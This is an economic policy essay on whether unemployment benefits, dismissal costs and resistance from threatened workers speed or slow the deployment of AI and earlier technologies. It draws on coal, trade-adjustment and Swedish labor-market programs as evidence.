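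At work, however, AI use is highest in the United States, which has the cheapest dismissal of the seven countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed, and lowest in Germany, France and Italy, where dismissal is expensive. The Eurostat figures also put Denmark and Sweden ahead of Germany, with France and Italy further behind. Dismissal costs would plausibly affect what employers do but not whether students use chatbots, so this is modest support for the view that these costs determine how quickly AI is deployed.

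The Netherlands does not fit the pattern, because its dismissal costs are about the same as Germany's but about 34% of Dutch firms use AI, compared with 26% in Germany. The data also cover too few countries to separate the effect of dismissal costs from the skeptics' explanations. Sweden and Italy, for example, differ in dismissal costs but also in computers, training, industries and management. A linear regression with six explanatory variables can fit seven countries perfectly, even if the variables are random numbers.

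### Evidence from industrial robots

Industrial robots replace workers more directly than chatbots usually do, and economists have had longer to study them. In *Robots and Labor Regulation* (2022), Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto compared 19 Western countries from 2006 to 2016 and found that those with stricter dismissal laws adopted fewer robots. They think such laws make investment riskier by raising the cost of adjusting the workforce. Presidente, by contrast, found more investment in robots where institutions favored workers.

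The two results can be partly reconciled. Traverso and colleagues found that the effect of dismissal law on robot adoption depended on how much capital an industry uses. Like Presidente, they suggest that firms with large fixed investments sometimes buy robots to limit workers' bargaining power. Strict dismissal law might therefore discourage robot adoption in most industries and encourage it in a few, in which case a country's total would depend on its mix of industries.

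The countries with the highest robot density support this reading. According to the International Federation of Robotics, South Korea had 1,012 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2023, Singapore had 770, China had 470 and Germany had 429. These countries have very different benefits, dismissal laws and political systems, but all of them have large electronics or car industries.

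Traverso and colleagues studied dismissal law rather than benefits, so their findings don't settle Frey's claim that generous benefits speed the adoption of labor-replacing technology. The robot studies are also about factories, where unions are often strong, whereas generative AI mostly affects office work.

### Use of AI is not replacement of workers

People who think absorption capacity matters can reply that adoption figures don't count the workers AI has replaced. If almost nobody in these countries has lost a job to AI yet, comparing the countries would show no effect of benefits, even if benefits later proved decisive.

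Henseke's own results support this reply. Workers who used AI were 13 percentage points more likely than similar workers to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say it had created new ones. But when he compared groups of occupations across countries, using a method designed to isolate the effect of AI, he detected no effect on either outcome. The differences between workers probably arose because people whose jobs were already changing were more likely to start using AI. Bick and colleagues found no clear link between an industry's use of AI and its employment in either Europe or the United States.

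Both worker surveys would also miss much of the replacement that occurred. They ask people about tools they knowingly use, so they leave out a system that processes claims without human involvement. They also interview only people who have jobs, so replacement can look like growing enthusiasm for AI. If 30 of an insurer's 100 employees use AI and the company dismisses 20 of those who don't, the adoption rate rises from 30% to 37.5%, although nobody new has started using it.

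Henseke's interviews are also old for this technology. Most took place about 18 months after ChatGPT came out, before companies had AI agents that could carry out long tasks by themselves. He expects levels of use to have changed considerably since then, but thinks the factors associated with adoption will be more lasting. Those factors may change, though, once employers are deciding whether to replace a department.

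This reply also weakens the case for absorption capacity, because its supporters can't then cite the same figures when they look favorable. If Denmark's modest share of individual users isn't evidence against the claim that flexicurity helps AI replace workers, its high share of firms using AI isn't evidence for it. The Eurostat survey could support a better test because it has a separate category for AI that automates workflows or assists in decisions, which is closer to replacing workers than AI that writes text. Economists could check whether countries with good benefits or cheap dismissal are further ahead in that category than in the others, although the category still combines automation with advice.

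The skeptics' evidence on training is ambiguous too, because training is one way for a state to absorb job losses. A country that keeps its workers' skills up to date may find it easier both to use AI and to move people out of jobs that AI has taken. But Henseke measured training that employed people or their employers paid for, while active labor market policy mostly serves people without work. Training also had no independent effect when he compared individual workers and accounted for their education, tasks and influence at work. Bick and colleagues found that AI training did not predict AI use once they accounted for encouragement and access to tools. The cross-country correlation may therefore reflect employers who invest in their staff in many ways, and it does not show that a government could speed up deployment by retraining the unemployed.

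## Whether threatened workers can slow a technology

Social insurance and repression can speed up deployment only if workers who fear for their jobs would otherwise slow it down. The view about dismissal costs also depends on workers' influence, since unions and their allies in parliament defend the laws that make dismissal expensive. But few of the many people who have lost work to new machines managed to stop the machines.

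### Losing income and losing power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, argue that the groups that block a technology are those that have political power and expect to lose it because of the technology. People who lose income but have no power, like the Luddites, can't block it, and people who are sure to keep their power have no reason to, because they can let the technology in and tax the gains.

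In the economists' model, a monopolist controls the government and must decide whether to admit a rival with a better technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he earns 20 from his business and 100 from taxing the public. Blocking the rival costs him 5. Admitting the rival ruins his business but lets him collect 30 by taxing the rival. If he is certain to stay in power, he gets 115 by blocking the rival and 130 by admitting it, so he admits it. Now suppose the technology would also enrich his opponents and cut his chance of staying in power to 75%. Admitting the rival is then worth 97.5 to him, so he blocks it.

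Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that railways spread unevenly because some elites feared losing political power. In 1850 the United States had 14,518 kilometers of track and Britain 9,797, while the Russian empire had 501. Landowners all over Europe stood to lose from industrialization, because growing cities raised wages and lowered rents. But British landowners trusted the House of Lords to protect them, and German landowners allied with industrialists and won tariffs on grain. In Russia and Austria-Hungary, landowners feared for the whole political order and opposed industry. Acemoglu and Robinson call this explanation speculative, and four countries are too few to establish it.

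*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006) argues that rulers tend to adopt new technology if they are secure, or if they have strong competitors and would otherwise lose office. Rulers who face little competition but still fear losing power are the most likely to block it. A foreign threat makes blocking less likely, as when defeat in the Crimean War led the Russian government to drop its opposition to industry.

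In one version of the model, new technology can endanger a ruler who has plenty of soldiers because he no longer knows where to send them. Suppose he has 100 units of troops and ten regions, and knows which two are rebellious. He sends 50 units to each, and each has a 1% chance of a successful revolt, so the total risk is about 2%. If the technology makes it impossible to predict which two regions will rebel, he has to put 10 units in every region. If the chance of success in a rebellious region then rises to 10%, the total risk is 19%. Police who have spent decades watching factory towns could have the same problem if AI displaced accountants and translators rather than factory workers.

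The theory is about rulers, but it also helps explain why some unions resist more than others. A dockworkers' union has power because it can close a port. It would lose that power if the cranes could run without its members, so it has reason to reject even a generous offer that it could not enforce later. People who lose their jobs can still vote, so if the theory is right, voters should often prefer to let a technology in and tax it, while unions that depend on the threat of a strike should try to keep it out.

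### Twenty technologies in 23 countries

Because nobody recorded how hard people lobbied against new technologies over the past two centuries, *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2006) uses indirect evidence. Comin and Hobijn reasoned that telegraph companies had a lot to gain from obstructing telephones, whereas the first telegraphs had no close competitor whose owners could lobby against them. If lobbying matters, political institutions that make politicians easy to influence should slow the spread of telephones more than the spread of telegraphs.

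"Lobbies and Technology Diffusion" tracks 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries between 1788 and 2001 and classifies them by whether each replaced something nearly as good. Telephones, cars, trucks, planes, steamships and most newer ways of making steel replaced a close competitor, while telegrams, personal computers and passenger railways did not. Freight railways counted as replacing one only in countries that had canals.

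The two economists then chose four features of a political system that should affect how hard it is to lobby. They expected lobbying to be harder in democracies, under civilian governments and where courts work well, and easier where the legislature can sell regulations without anyone else's approval. Their regression estimates how much each feature affects the spread of a technology, and how much larger the effect is when the technology has a close competitor. It also accounts for income, schooling, electricity production and the usual pace of each technology in each period.

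This second comparison makes the test useful. Rich, well-governed countries adopt almost everything sooner, so a link between democracy and telephone adoption would prove little by itself. Good government in general should speed the spread of telegraphs as much as telephones, so if it speeds telephones more, lobbying by the telegraph companies is a plausible reason.

All four features had a significantly larger effect on technologies with a close competitor, and in the expected direction. Comin and Hobijn estimate that the extra effect equals about half of the variation in how far those technologies had spread. When they used only changes within countries over time, the extra effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half and were no longer statistically significant, while the effect of the legislature's independence remained.

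In China, for example, boat owners obstructed railways, as did officials who profited from shipping tax rice by canal, and by the end of the 19th century the country had 829 kilometers of track. Portugal was about as undemocratic and a hundredth of the size, but it had almost three times as much. The economists attribute the difference to Portugal's lack of navigable rivers, which left nobody to lobby against trains. This explanation is too simple, since boats had long carried port wine down the Douro, and Chinese officials also worried that railways would help foreign armies.

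The study is good evidence that organized interests can slow a technology, but the interests it examines are companies. In the model, the owner of the old technology pays legislators out of his profits. The economists also ran a second version that counted only industries with high start-up costs, reasoning that small competing producers earn too little to buy influence. Workers are more like those small producers than like the telegraph company, unless they have a union.

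The industrial robot is the only technology on the list that directly replaces workers, and Comin and Hobijn put it with the technologies that had no close competitor. This is debatable, because they class planes as having a close competitor, although they estimate that planes were at most four or five times as fast as what came before and that robots raised productivity by a factor of up to four. They justify the distinction partly by the new kinds of flexible manufacturing that robots made possible. Either way, they did not test whether the workers whom robots replaced slowed the spread of robots.

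The results on democracy may not carry over to workers either. Democracy helped new technologies in this study, supposedly because voters punish politicians who sell favors to a few companies. When the people seeking favors are a large share of the voters, elections could have the opposite effect. The study also doesn't cover rulers who block a technology to stay in power. Comin and Hobijn (2005) acknowledge this gap in an earlier version of the study and say they may therefore underestimate how much politics slows technology.

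### Ports, taxis and car factories

American dockworkers have had the clearest recent success against automation. In June 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association broke off contract talks because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using a gate that processed trucks without union labor. In October its members closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. The union and the port employers settled wages first, with a raise of about 62% over six years, and reached a deal on automation in January 2025. The contract, which runs until September 2030, keeps a 2018 ban on fully automated terminals. Employers can introduce partly automated equipment, but they must agree on staffing with the union, which said openly that it aimed to protect jobs.

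In January 2026 Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, proposed allowing robotaxis outside New York City. Taxi drivers and transport unions objected, citing both safety and jobs, and in February she withdrew the plan because it lacked support in the legislature. The unions needed only about a month because New York law already restricted driverless cars, so they just had to prevent a change.

In California, state agencies license robotaxis, and Waymo, which runs most of them, expanded in San Francisco despite the city's complaints about cars blocking fire engines. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, backed a bill to require a human in heavy driverless trucks. The legislature passed it by a large majority in 2023 and a similar one in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In April 2025 the state's motor vehicle department proposed lifting its ban on heavy driverless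 trucks.

Supporters of the California bills mostly argued that the trucks were unsafe. They may well have been sincere, but legislators who want to save drivers' jobs have a good reason to cite safety, because regulators can usually ban a vehicle for being dangerous but not for replacing drivers. It is therefore hard to tell from the official reason how much fear of job losses contributed to a delay.

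India's road transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in 2017 that he would not allow driverless cars. He repeated this in December 2023, explaining that they would put seven or eight million drivers out of work. This is close to Frey's technology trap, since he acted on the fear of unemployment before any drivers had lost their jobs. His opposition probably delayed little, because Indian traffic is difficult for driverless cars and no company was about to launch a large service.

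Hyundai Motor announced in January 2026 that it would use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at its factory in the American state of Georgia from 2028. Later that month its South Korean union, citing concern about jobs, declared that not one such robot could enter a workplace without an agreement between labor and management. The union can press this demand through collective bargaining, but its members don't work in Georgia. Hyundai can therefore introduce the robots there without the union's agreement, much as English mill owners built away from towns with organized workers.

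Resistance in these cases worked best where a small group could stop something valuable, or where the technology needed a new law. Most office work meets neither condition. An insurer in the United States doesn't need a permit to process claims with AI, and its claims handlers probably don't have a union. News coverage is also a poor guide to how common resistance is, because it misses offices that install AI without an argument and managers who drop a project to avoid one.

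### What information does to public opinion

Office workers who want to slow AI will mostly have to do it as voters, and many seem willing to support restrictions. Frey and Rahbari cite a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 85% of Americans favored limiting machines to hazardous work. But people can support a restriction in a survey without giving anything up, and researchers have tried to find out how much of that support remains when people learn more or have to act.

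Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments in late 2024, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Some read nothing, and others read an invented politician's statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who read the pessimistic statement were also more likely than those who read the optimistic one to want a tax on robots.

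The effects on political action were weaker. The researchers offered everyone a choice of real online petitions. The pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign, and the other two made them about 3 points less willing. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found that the differences in policy views had disappeared. The researchers suggest that this is partly why parties rarely campaign on AI.

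Other experiments found no effect on policy views. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) describes three in which Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, made people more aware of workplace automation. Support for policies to prepare workers did not rise. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) told 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States about a manufacturer introducing a new technology. Some learned only about the job losses and wage cuts, and others also learned about the benefits. Support for eight policies, including a tax on automation, was the same in every group. This shows that learning about the benefits doesn't change people's policy views, but because every group read about automation, it doesn't show that automation itself has no effect.

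Some studies did find effects, but not always on the policies that would slow technology:

- Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a summary of an experiment by the economists Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh, reports that fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills.
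- Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings on automation and jobs. This reduced their worries, but changed their policy demands in opposite directions depending on what they had believed before.
- Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had some of 1,041 British adults use generative AI. Those who did liked the technology more and didn't feel more at risk, yet they became more supportive of social policy.
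- Anelli and colleagues (2025), whom Battiston and colleagues cite, showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own job. This affected support for a tax on automation and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

The last experiment may come closest to what would happen if AI replaced many workers, because it focused on threats to participants' own jobs instead of describing the economy. That difference would also explain some of the null results, since an American accountant who reads about a car factory has little reason to change her mind. But a survey can't reproduce the experience of losing a job, and opinions could harden once people know someone who has lost one.

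Displaced workers can have a large effect on politics without slowing the technology that displaced them, if they blame something else for their losses. *Misattributed blame* argues that workers threatened by automation often blame globalization, and so demand policies that do little for them. In the 2016 American election, Donald Trump gained most over the previous Republican candidate in places that had adopted more robots, as Frey and Rahbari note, although he campaigned on trade and immigration. AI might be easier to blame, because it is more visible to the people it replaces than a robot in another company's factory.

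### Whether compensation buys consent

The view that social insurance speeds deployment assumes that people who expect compensation stop demanding restrictions. None of these experiments tested this by promising compensation to a random half of participants and then asking all of them whether the government should restrict the technology.

*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* reports a survey and an experiment in Spain. Most workers thought new technology had a good effect on their workplace, and few people overall wanted to slow its adoption. But the workers who worried about losing their jobs to technology wanted the government to slow it down, and there was little sign that they were more likely than others to ask for compensation. If that is typical, better benefits may not reduce threatened workers' resistance.

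*What is Work For?* (2026) reports other surveys, which asked 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India whether they would give up work for money. Most would stop working if they received their current salary as a guaranteed income, but about a fifth would not stop even for 120% of it. That fifth may include many of the people the invented example leaves out, who would resist a technology even if fully compensated.

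*On paying workers to stop working*, which combines three experiments with more than 7,500 Americans, similarly found that many people resist giving up work. They were more willing to halve their hours than to stop working entirely, even at full pay. But workers whose jobs were at risk from automation or offshoring felt less attached to their work and were more willing to accept government compensation for leaving it. This last result is more favorable to the insurance view, because AI would affect these workers first. The experiments also suggest that spending money on shorter hours might reduce resistance more than spending the same amount on benefits.

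However, someone who would refuse a buyout to leave nursing might still vote for a party that welcomes AI. In *What is Work For?*, British workers who valued their jobs for status or community were somewhat further to the left economically if they expected AI to replace them, so they seemed to want more redistribution as well as respect. The difference was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation for the community-minded group, and the survey can't show which belief came first.

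Lower prices may be a form of compensation that reaches everyone. In the four-country experiment, people rated the fairness of the manufacturer's decision at 3.19 out of 5 when prices stayed the same and 3.52 when they fell by half. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, a survey of 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, found that price changes mattered to respondents at least as much as jobs. When the researchers asked what the government should do, people of all parties chose retraining first and stricter regulation second, according to Northeastern University. They therefore wanted both help for workers and regulation that could slow deployment.

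In 1960 the union of American West Coast dockworkers agreed to let employers bring in labor-saving machines in return for about 5 million dollars a year, paid into a fund that guaranteed earnings and financed early retirement. The deal fits the insurance view, but it also fits the theory of political losers, because the union kept control of the remaining dock work and could still close the ports if the employers broke their promises. In 1971 the union began a 134-day strike, partly over who would pack the containers that had since taken over the trade.

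## Whether retraining and income support have worked

The American dockworkers who accepted machines in 1960 had a private agreement that they could enforce themselves, but most people who lose their jobs depend on public programs. If those programs reach few of them or leave them poor, other workers have little reason to accept new machines. A program that keeps the old industry alive may also delay technological change, even if it satisfies everyone.

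### Coal in the Ruhr

West Germany's hard coal mines, most of them in the Ruhr, employed about 600,000 people in 1957, when imported oil and coal began to undercut them. The last mine closed in 2018. According to *German Just Transition* (Furnaro, Herpich and colleagues, 2021), none of the miners went directly into unemployment, as they either retired early or moved to another job.

The decline was fast at first. The mines lost 313,000 jobs in ten years, more than the whole British coal industry employed in 1980. The Ruhr could absorb these losses because West Germany was in its postwar boom, and miners could find work in steel and metalworking. The government offered short-term jobs to 16,000 workers and early retirement to others, and provided some retraining, partly with money from a tax on imported oil. The coal crisis did not affect the region's unemployment rate until the mid-1960s.

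After that, public money slowed the decline. In 1968, 25 mining companies merged into one, which sold its coal to steelworks and power stations under purchase agreements. The state subsidized these sales because German coal cost more than imported coal. Direct and indirect subsidies totaled 331 billion euros from 1950 to 2008, or about 550,000 euros for each job that existed in 1957. By 2005 the subsidy was 75,000 euros a year per employee, more than the average miner earned.

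Early retirement depended on adjustment money, a payment the government introduced in 1971. An underground miner who lost his job after turning 50 could draw it for up to five years, until his regular pension began. If it came to less than 60% of his former pay, his employer had to add to it.

In 2007, when the industry still had 33,000 employees, a law set 2018 as the end of the subsidies. Critics argued that stopping in 2012 would save 4 to 10 billion euros, some of which could pay for retraining. The union, the mining company and many Social Democrats held out for 2018 so that more miners could reach retirement age. In return, according to the World Resources Institute's *Germany*, miners gave up wage increases and shared shifts to avoid layoffs.

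A hypothetical company shows why the extra years mattered. Its workers are spread evenly over the ages from 25 to 64, and it stops hiring. If it lets people retire at 50, 37.5% can leave at once. If it keeps the retirement age at 65 and waits 11 years, 27.5% retire. If it lowers the retirement age to 50 and waits 11 years, 65% can retire without any dismissals, and the other 35% need other work.

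The delay also held back new industries. Coal and steel companies owned much of the usable land in the Ruhr. Some refused to sell it because they feared new businesses would compete for their skilled workers, so new companies settled elsewhere. Furnaro and colleagues conclude that the early policies, which were meant to preserve the old industries, prevented a transition and left large public debts.

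Germany is using early retirement again as it closes its remaining coal mines and power plants. In *Coal phase-out could be cheaper than currently implemented in Germany*, von Lampe (2024) describes a 5-billion-euro program that lets workers retire at 58 without deductions, and a study that concluded that helping them change jobs would be much more efficient. *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* found compensation policies in every country with an ambitious plan to give up coal. Germany's cost about 66 billion dollars. Governments evidently think they have to pay, but a smaller sum might also have worked.

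### Coal in Britain after the strike

British miners struck for a year in 1984 and 1985 to stop the government from closing mines, but they lost. A third of the mines closed in 1985 and 1986, and by 1994 only 26 of more than 200 were left. More than 200,000 miners had lost their jobs since 1980, almost 90% of the workforce.

*Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) compares 2,152 people who left mining for good between 1979 and 1995 with factory workers of similar age, pay and hours. A year after losing their jobs, the miners earned 80 to 90% less than the factory workers, counting those without work as earning nothing. Fifteen years later they still earned 20 to 30% less. In total they lost four to six years' pay, against a comparable estimate of 1.7 years' pay over two decades for American workers in mass layoffs.

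These figures leave out benefits and redundancy payments and count anyone who became self-employed as having no earnings, so they overstate the loss of income. But British factories were also cutting jobs in these years, so the miners may have done even worse compared with the whole workforce.

Many former miners never appeared in the unemployment figures. Of the people who had been miners in 1981, only about 30% had a job ten years later, and around half said they were permanently sick or had retired early. The benefit system encouraged this. *Changes in unemployment and permanent sickness in England's East Midlands coalfields, 1971–2011* (Sinnett and Norman, 2023) explains that from 1986 sickness benefits rose relative to unemployment benefit, while the rules for unemployed people became stricter. People on incapacity benefit did not have to report every two weeks or look for work. *Changes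 in the profile of men claiming incapacity benefit* cites an estimate that up to a million claimants across Britain were hidden unemployed.

Many former miners were ill, since coal dust damages the lungs, and in 1996 about 33,500 received benefits for conditions caused by mining. But illness and unemployment are hard to separate, because a man with bad lungs might have kept working if there had been a job nearby that he could do. Sinnett and Norman found that in the East Midlands, unemployment fell faster in the coalfields than elsewhere from 1971 to 2011, while the gap in permanent sickness between the coalfields and other areas widened.

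The government also tried to bring in new jobs, starting a £365 million program in 1996 to clean up 56 former mines for new employers. Later governments extended it to 86. By 2004 the coalfields had replaced about 60% of the lost jobs, but much of this was due to national economic growth. *The State of the Coalfields 2024* (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, 2024) reports 57 jobs for every 100 working-age residents, compared with 73 nationally, and one in six working-age residents claiming an out-of-work benefit. Nearly all the former miners have now reached pension age, so these figures mostly describe their children and grandchildren.

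Both countries therefore paid many miners to stop working. Germany did so openly, through a pension that the union had helped negotiate, while Britain used sickness benefits meant for another purpose. The British approach closed the mines decades sooner, but it brought a year-long strike, large losses for the miners and a benefits bill that continued long after the mines closed. The German approach protected the miners and avoided a similar conflict, but the public paid for expensive coal until 2018. Neither did much to move people into new careers. NewClimate Institute (2022) found that support in former coal regions limited poverty and unemployment but widely failed to get workers into secure jobs.

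### American workers who lost jobs to trade

The United States tried to compensate workers for the effects of freer trade without slowing it. President Kennedy needed the unions' support to lower tariffs in 1962, and Aho and Bayard (1984), in *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance*, describe trade adjustment assistance as part of the package that secured their support. Workers who could show that imports had cost them their jobs would receive up to 75% of their former wage for a year, including unemployment insurance, and for another 26 weeks if they were in training. They could also apply for help with moving.

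*Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reports that the US program for workers displaced by trade paid nobody for more than six years. Workers filed 26 applications in that time, and the government rejected them all because Congress had written strict conditions and officials interpreted them even more strictly. By the 1970s unions were calling the program "burial insurance". Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then cut the payments and approved less than 15% of claims, down from 81% in 1980.

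US Trade Adjustment Assistance was most generous after 2009, when workers in training could draw payments for up to two and a half years and service workers qualified for the first time. Workers aged 50 or over could also get wage insurance, which covered half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one, up to 10,000 dollars over two years. A machinist whose pay fell from 45,000 dollars a year to 33,000 would have received 6,000 dollars a year until she reached the limit. Unlike unemployment benefit, wage insurance pays people only once they are back at work.

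Evaluators disagree about whether Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) raised earnings. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment insurance. After four years, the participants had almost caught up in employment and pay but had not made up for the income they lost while training. The evaluators estimated that the program's cost to society exceeded its benefits by $53,802 per participant. They warned that four years might be too short, that the Great Recession might have distorted the result, and that the participants might have differed from the comparison group in ways the data did not show.

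The economist Benjamin Hyman dealt with the last problem by using differences between the Labor Department investigators who decided which groups of workers qualified. Some approved far more petitions than others from the same industries. Since it was largely a matter of chance which investigator a group got, he could compare workers who had a lenient one with workers who had a strict one. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022), which uses census records on 300,000 workers, he estimates that approved workers earned $50,000 more over ten years. The yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade, though it faded only in states where training was short.

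The two amounts measure different things. The 53,802 dollars is a net loss to society that includes the government's costs, while the 50,000 dollars is extra pay for workers. But Hyman also found a positive return for society, so the findings do conflict. Part of the conflict must come from the length of the studies, because after four years a participant has already lost wages to training and has collected only some of the benefit. Hyman's method also mainly measures the effect on borderline groups that a strict investigator would have rejected. His estimate is still more convincing, because it doesn't depend on finding a comparison group that resembles the participants in every important way.

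The evidence on wage insurance is better still. Hyman and two colleagues compared workers just above the program's minimum age of 50 with workers just below it. Those who qualified were more likely to have a job during the first two years and earned $18,000 more over four years, and the program returned more money to the government than it cost. These results may not hold for a 25-year-old, who has a lower former wage to insure.

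Trade Adjustment Assistance is also one of the few programs that can be used to test whether compensation reduces resistance. Leibenluft cites three studies that suggest it does. In the 2004 election, job losses to foreign competition hurt the governing party more in places where the government had turned down more applicants. Counties with a history of successful petitions asked for fewer tariffs, and in 2016 counties with higher approval rates voted slightly less for Donald Trump. Officials did not approve petitions at random, so other differences between the counties may explain some of these results. Still, these studies come closer to testing Frey's argument than experiments in which people only read about job losses.

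Most of the affected workers never got help from Trade Adjustment Assistance. Imports from China eliminated up to 2 million American jobs in the early and mid-2000s, but from 2004 to 2006 the program covered an average of about 130,000 people a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cited the 2012 evaluation and three earlier ones as reasons to let the program expire. It expired in July 2022, and the government stopped certifying new workers. *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024) counts 6,886 participants in fiscal year 2023, compared with more than 100,000 newly certified workers in a normal year. The program was affordable, at about 750 million dollars a year according to the Alliance for American Manufacturing's *Why Did Congress Let This Successful Job Retraining Program Expire?*

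Americans who lose their jobs to automation have had to rely on the general retraining system, which operates under the 2014 Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) concludes that this system has largely failed to make workers more resilient to automation. But very few people in the study received formal retraining, so the finding is stronger evidence about a small and complicated system than about retraining itself.

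### Sweden's plan to close weak firms

Sweden's unions made displacement part of their own policy. Around 1950 Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, economists at the main trade union confederation, proposed equal pay for similar work, whether or not the employer was profitable.

Suppose one factory could pay 12 kronor an hour and another only 8. If their workers bargained separately, wages would settle near those amounts and both factories would survive. If the unions demand 10 from both, the weak factory has to modernize or close, while the strong one pays less than it could and has money to expand. The state then trains the weak factory's workers and helps them move to the strong one. Sweden depended on exports, so its unions had good reason to want their members in firms that could compete abroad.

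The state spent heavily on its part of the plan. Forslund and Krueger, in *An Evaluation of the Swedish Active Labor Market Policy*, put government spending on labor market programs at about 3% of national income in 1990, compared with 2% in Germany and less than 0.5% in the United States. This paid for training, temporary public jobs, hiring subsidies and grants for moving, as well as unemployment benefits. In the 1960s as much as 1% of the population of the high-unemployment north moved with assistance, according to Molinder (2022), in *How effective are mobility subsidies in targeting the unemployed?*

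*Functionality, Limits and Contradictions of Active Labor Market Policies* argues that Sweden's labor market programs forced some workers to change both job and industry, and that Swedish business was the real beneficiary. Unemployment stayed low through the 1970s and 1980s, and several prominent economists credited the programs. But there is no way to observe what unemployment would have been without them, and the postwar boom would have made it easier to place people in new jobs under any system.

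When whole towns were at risk, Swedish governments departed from the plan. In 1977 the state took over most of the failing shipyards and subsidized them for years. After it gave up on the yards in Uddevalla and Malmö in the 1980s, Volvo and Saab opened car factories there with state support, and both factories closed within a few years. Governments with weaker retraining and income support will probably find it harder than Sweden did to let failing industries close.

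The recession of the early 1990s was a more severe test. Unemployment rose from under 2% to more than 8%, and by the middle of the decade about another 5% of the labor force was in labor market programs. Participants could renew their right to unemployment benefits, so many probably enrolled for the income rather than the skills. They also did not count as unemployed, much like British miners on sickness benefits. The programs were designed to move people into growing firms, but too few firms were growing.

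### From mines to offices

Office workers should find it easier to recover from losing their jobs than miners did. Coal mines were often in remote places with few other employers, and mining skills are hard to use elsewhere. Claims handlers and translators mostly live in or near cities, and British coalfields with good connections to cities recovered better than isolated ones. Displaced office workers might therefore lose closer to 1.7 years' pay than the four to six that miners lost.

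AI could reduce the demand for claims handlers in every city at once. The Ruhr's miners moved into steel because steel was growing, and career advice would not have helped them if it had not been. The main uncertainty in applying the lessons of coal to AI is which office jobs, if any, will grow fast enough to take in people from the others.

Early retirement is also a poor fit for job losses from AI so far, since the clearest losses are among people in their early twenties. If a state pays people who lose their jobs 60% of a 40,000-euro salary, supporting a 60-year-old until she turns 65 costs 120,000 euros, while supporting a 30-year-old to the same age costs 840,000 euros and the country loses 35 years of her work.

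Office workers may also get less support than miners because they are less able to exert political pressure. The Ruhr's miners had one main employer, one union and influential allies in parliament, and in 2007 their union gained a seat on the board of the foundation that oversees the industry's legacy. Claims handlers spread across 200 insurers lack these advantages.

Aid for scattered job losses is also difficult to administer. Trade Adjustment Assistance took years to approve its first petition, even though officials could check whether a factory had lost sales to imports. It is much harder to prove that AI caused a layoff at a company that was also losing customers. Leibenluft therefore thinks most help should be available to anyone who loses a job, whatever the reason, with targeted programs as a supplement. He also points out that it would be unfair to give a well-paid worker more help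 than a low-paid one only because AI caused the job loss.

### Measures since 2025

Governments have so far mostly extended existing policies, and they did not design many of the measures below with AI in mind.

| Place | Measure | Stage | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Workforce Pell Grants | Law since July 2025, grants from July 2026 | Pays for job courses of 8 to 15 weeks for students with low incomes |
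| United States | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Bill, November 2025 | Would make large employers report jobs lost to AI |
| United States | TAA Modernization Act | Bill, March 2026 | Would restore Trade Adjustment Assistance |
| European Union | Change to the Globalisation Adjustment Fund | Proposed April 2025 | Would help workers before they are dismissed |
| United Kingdom | New unemployment insurance | Proposed March 2025 | Would pay more than the present benefit, for a limited time |
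| Singapore | Jobseeker Support | In force since April 2025 | Pays up to 6,000 Singapore dollars over six months |
| Singapore | Mid-career training allowance | In force since 2025 | Pays people over 40 half their former income during full-time courses, up to 3,000 Singapore dollars a month |
| South Korea | Employment insurance based on income | Proposed July 2025 | Would cover more people with several small jobs |

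The grants are the closest thing to new retraining money in the United States. A course qualifies only if at least 70% of its students finish and at least 70% find work. This rule should exclude the worst courses, but colleges can meet it by admitting people who would have found work anyway. South Korea's main AI law, which took effect in January 2026, promotes the industry and regulates risky uses but creates no benefits for displaced workers.

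Singapore has gone furthest in turning its plans into payments. Its unemployment support is limited to people who earned no more than 5,000 Singapore dollars a month, which excludes many office workers. Someone at that limit gets 20% of her former income over six months. The training allowance is more generous, but a 23-year-old does not qualify for it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *TAA Modernization Act* (2026) would bring back the program as it stood in June 2021, including wage insurance, which none of the other measures in the table offers. It would also let a single worker file a petition. But it would still cover only people who lose their jobs to trade, so a claims handler whose work went to an AI system would not qualify, though one whose employer moved her work to India might.

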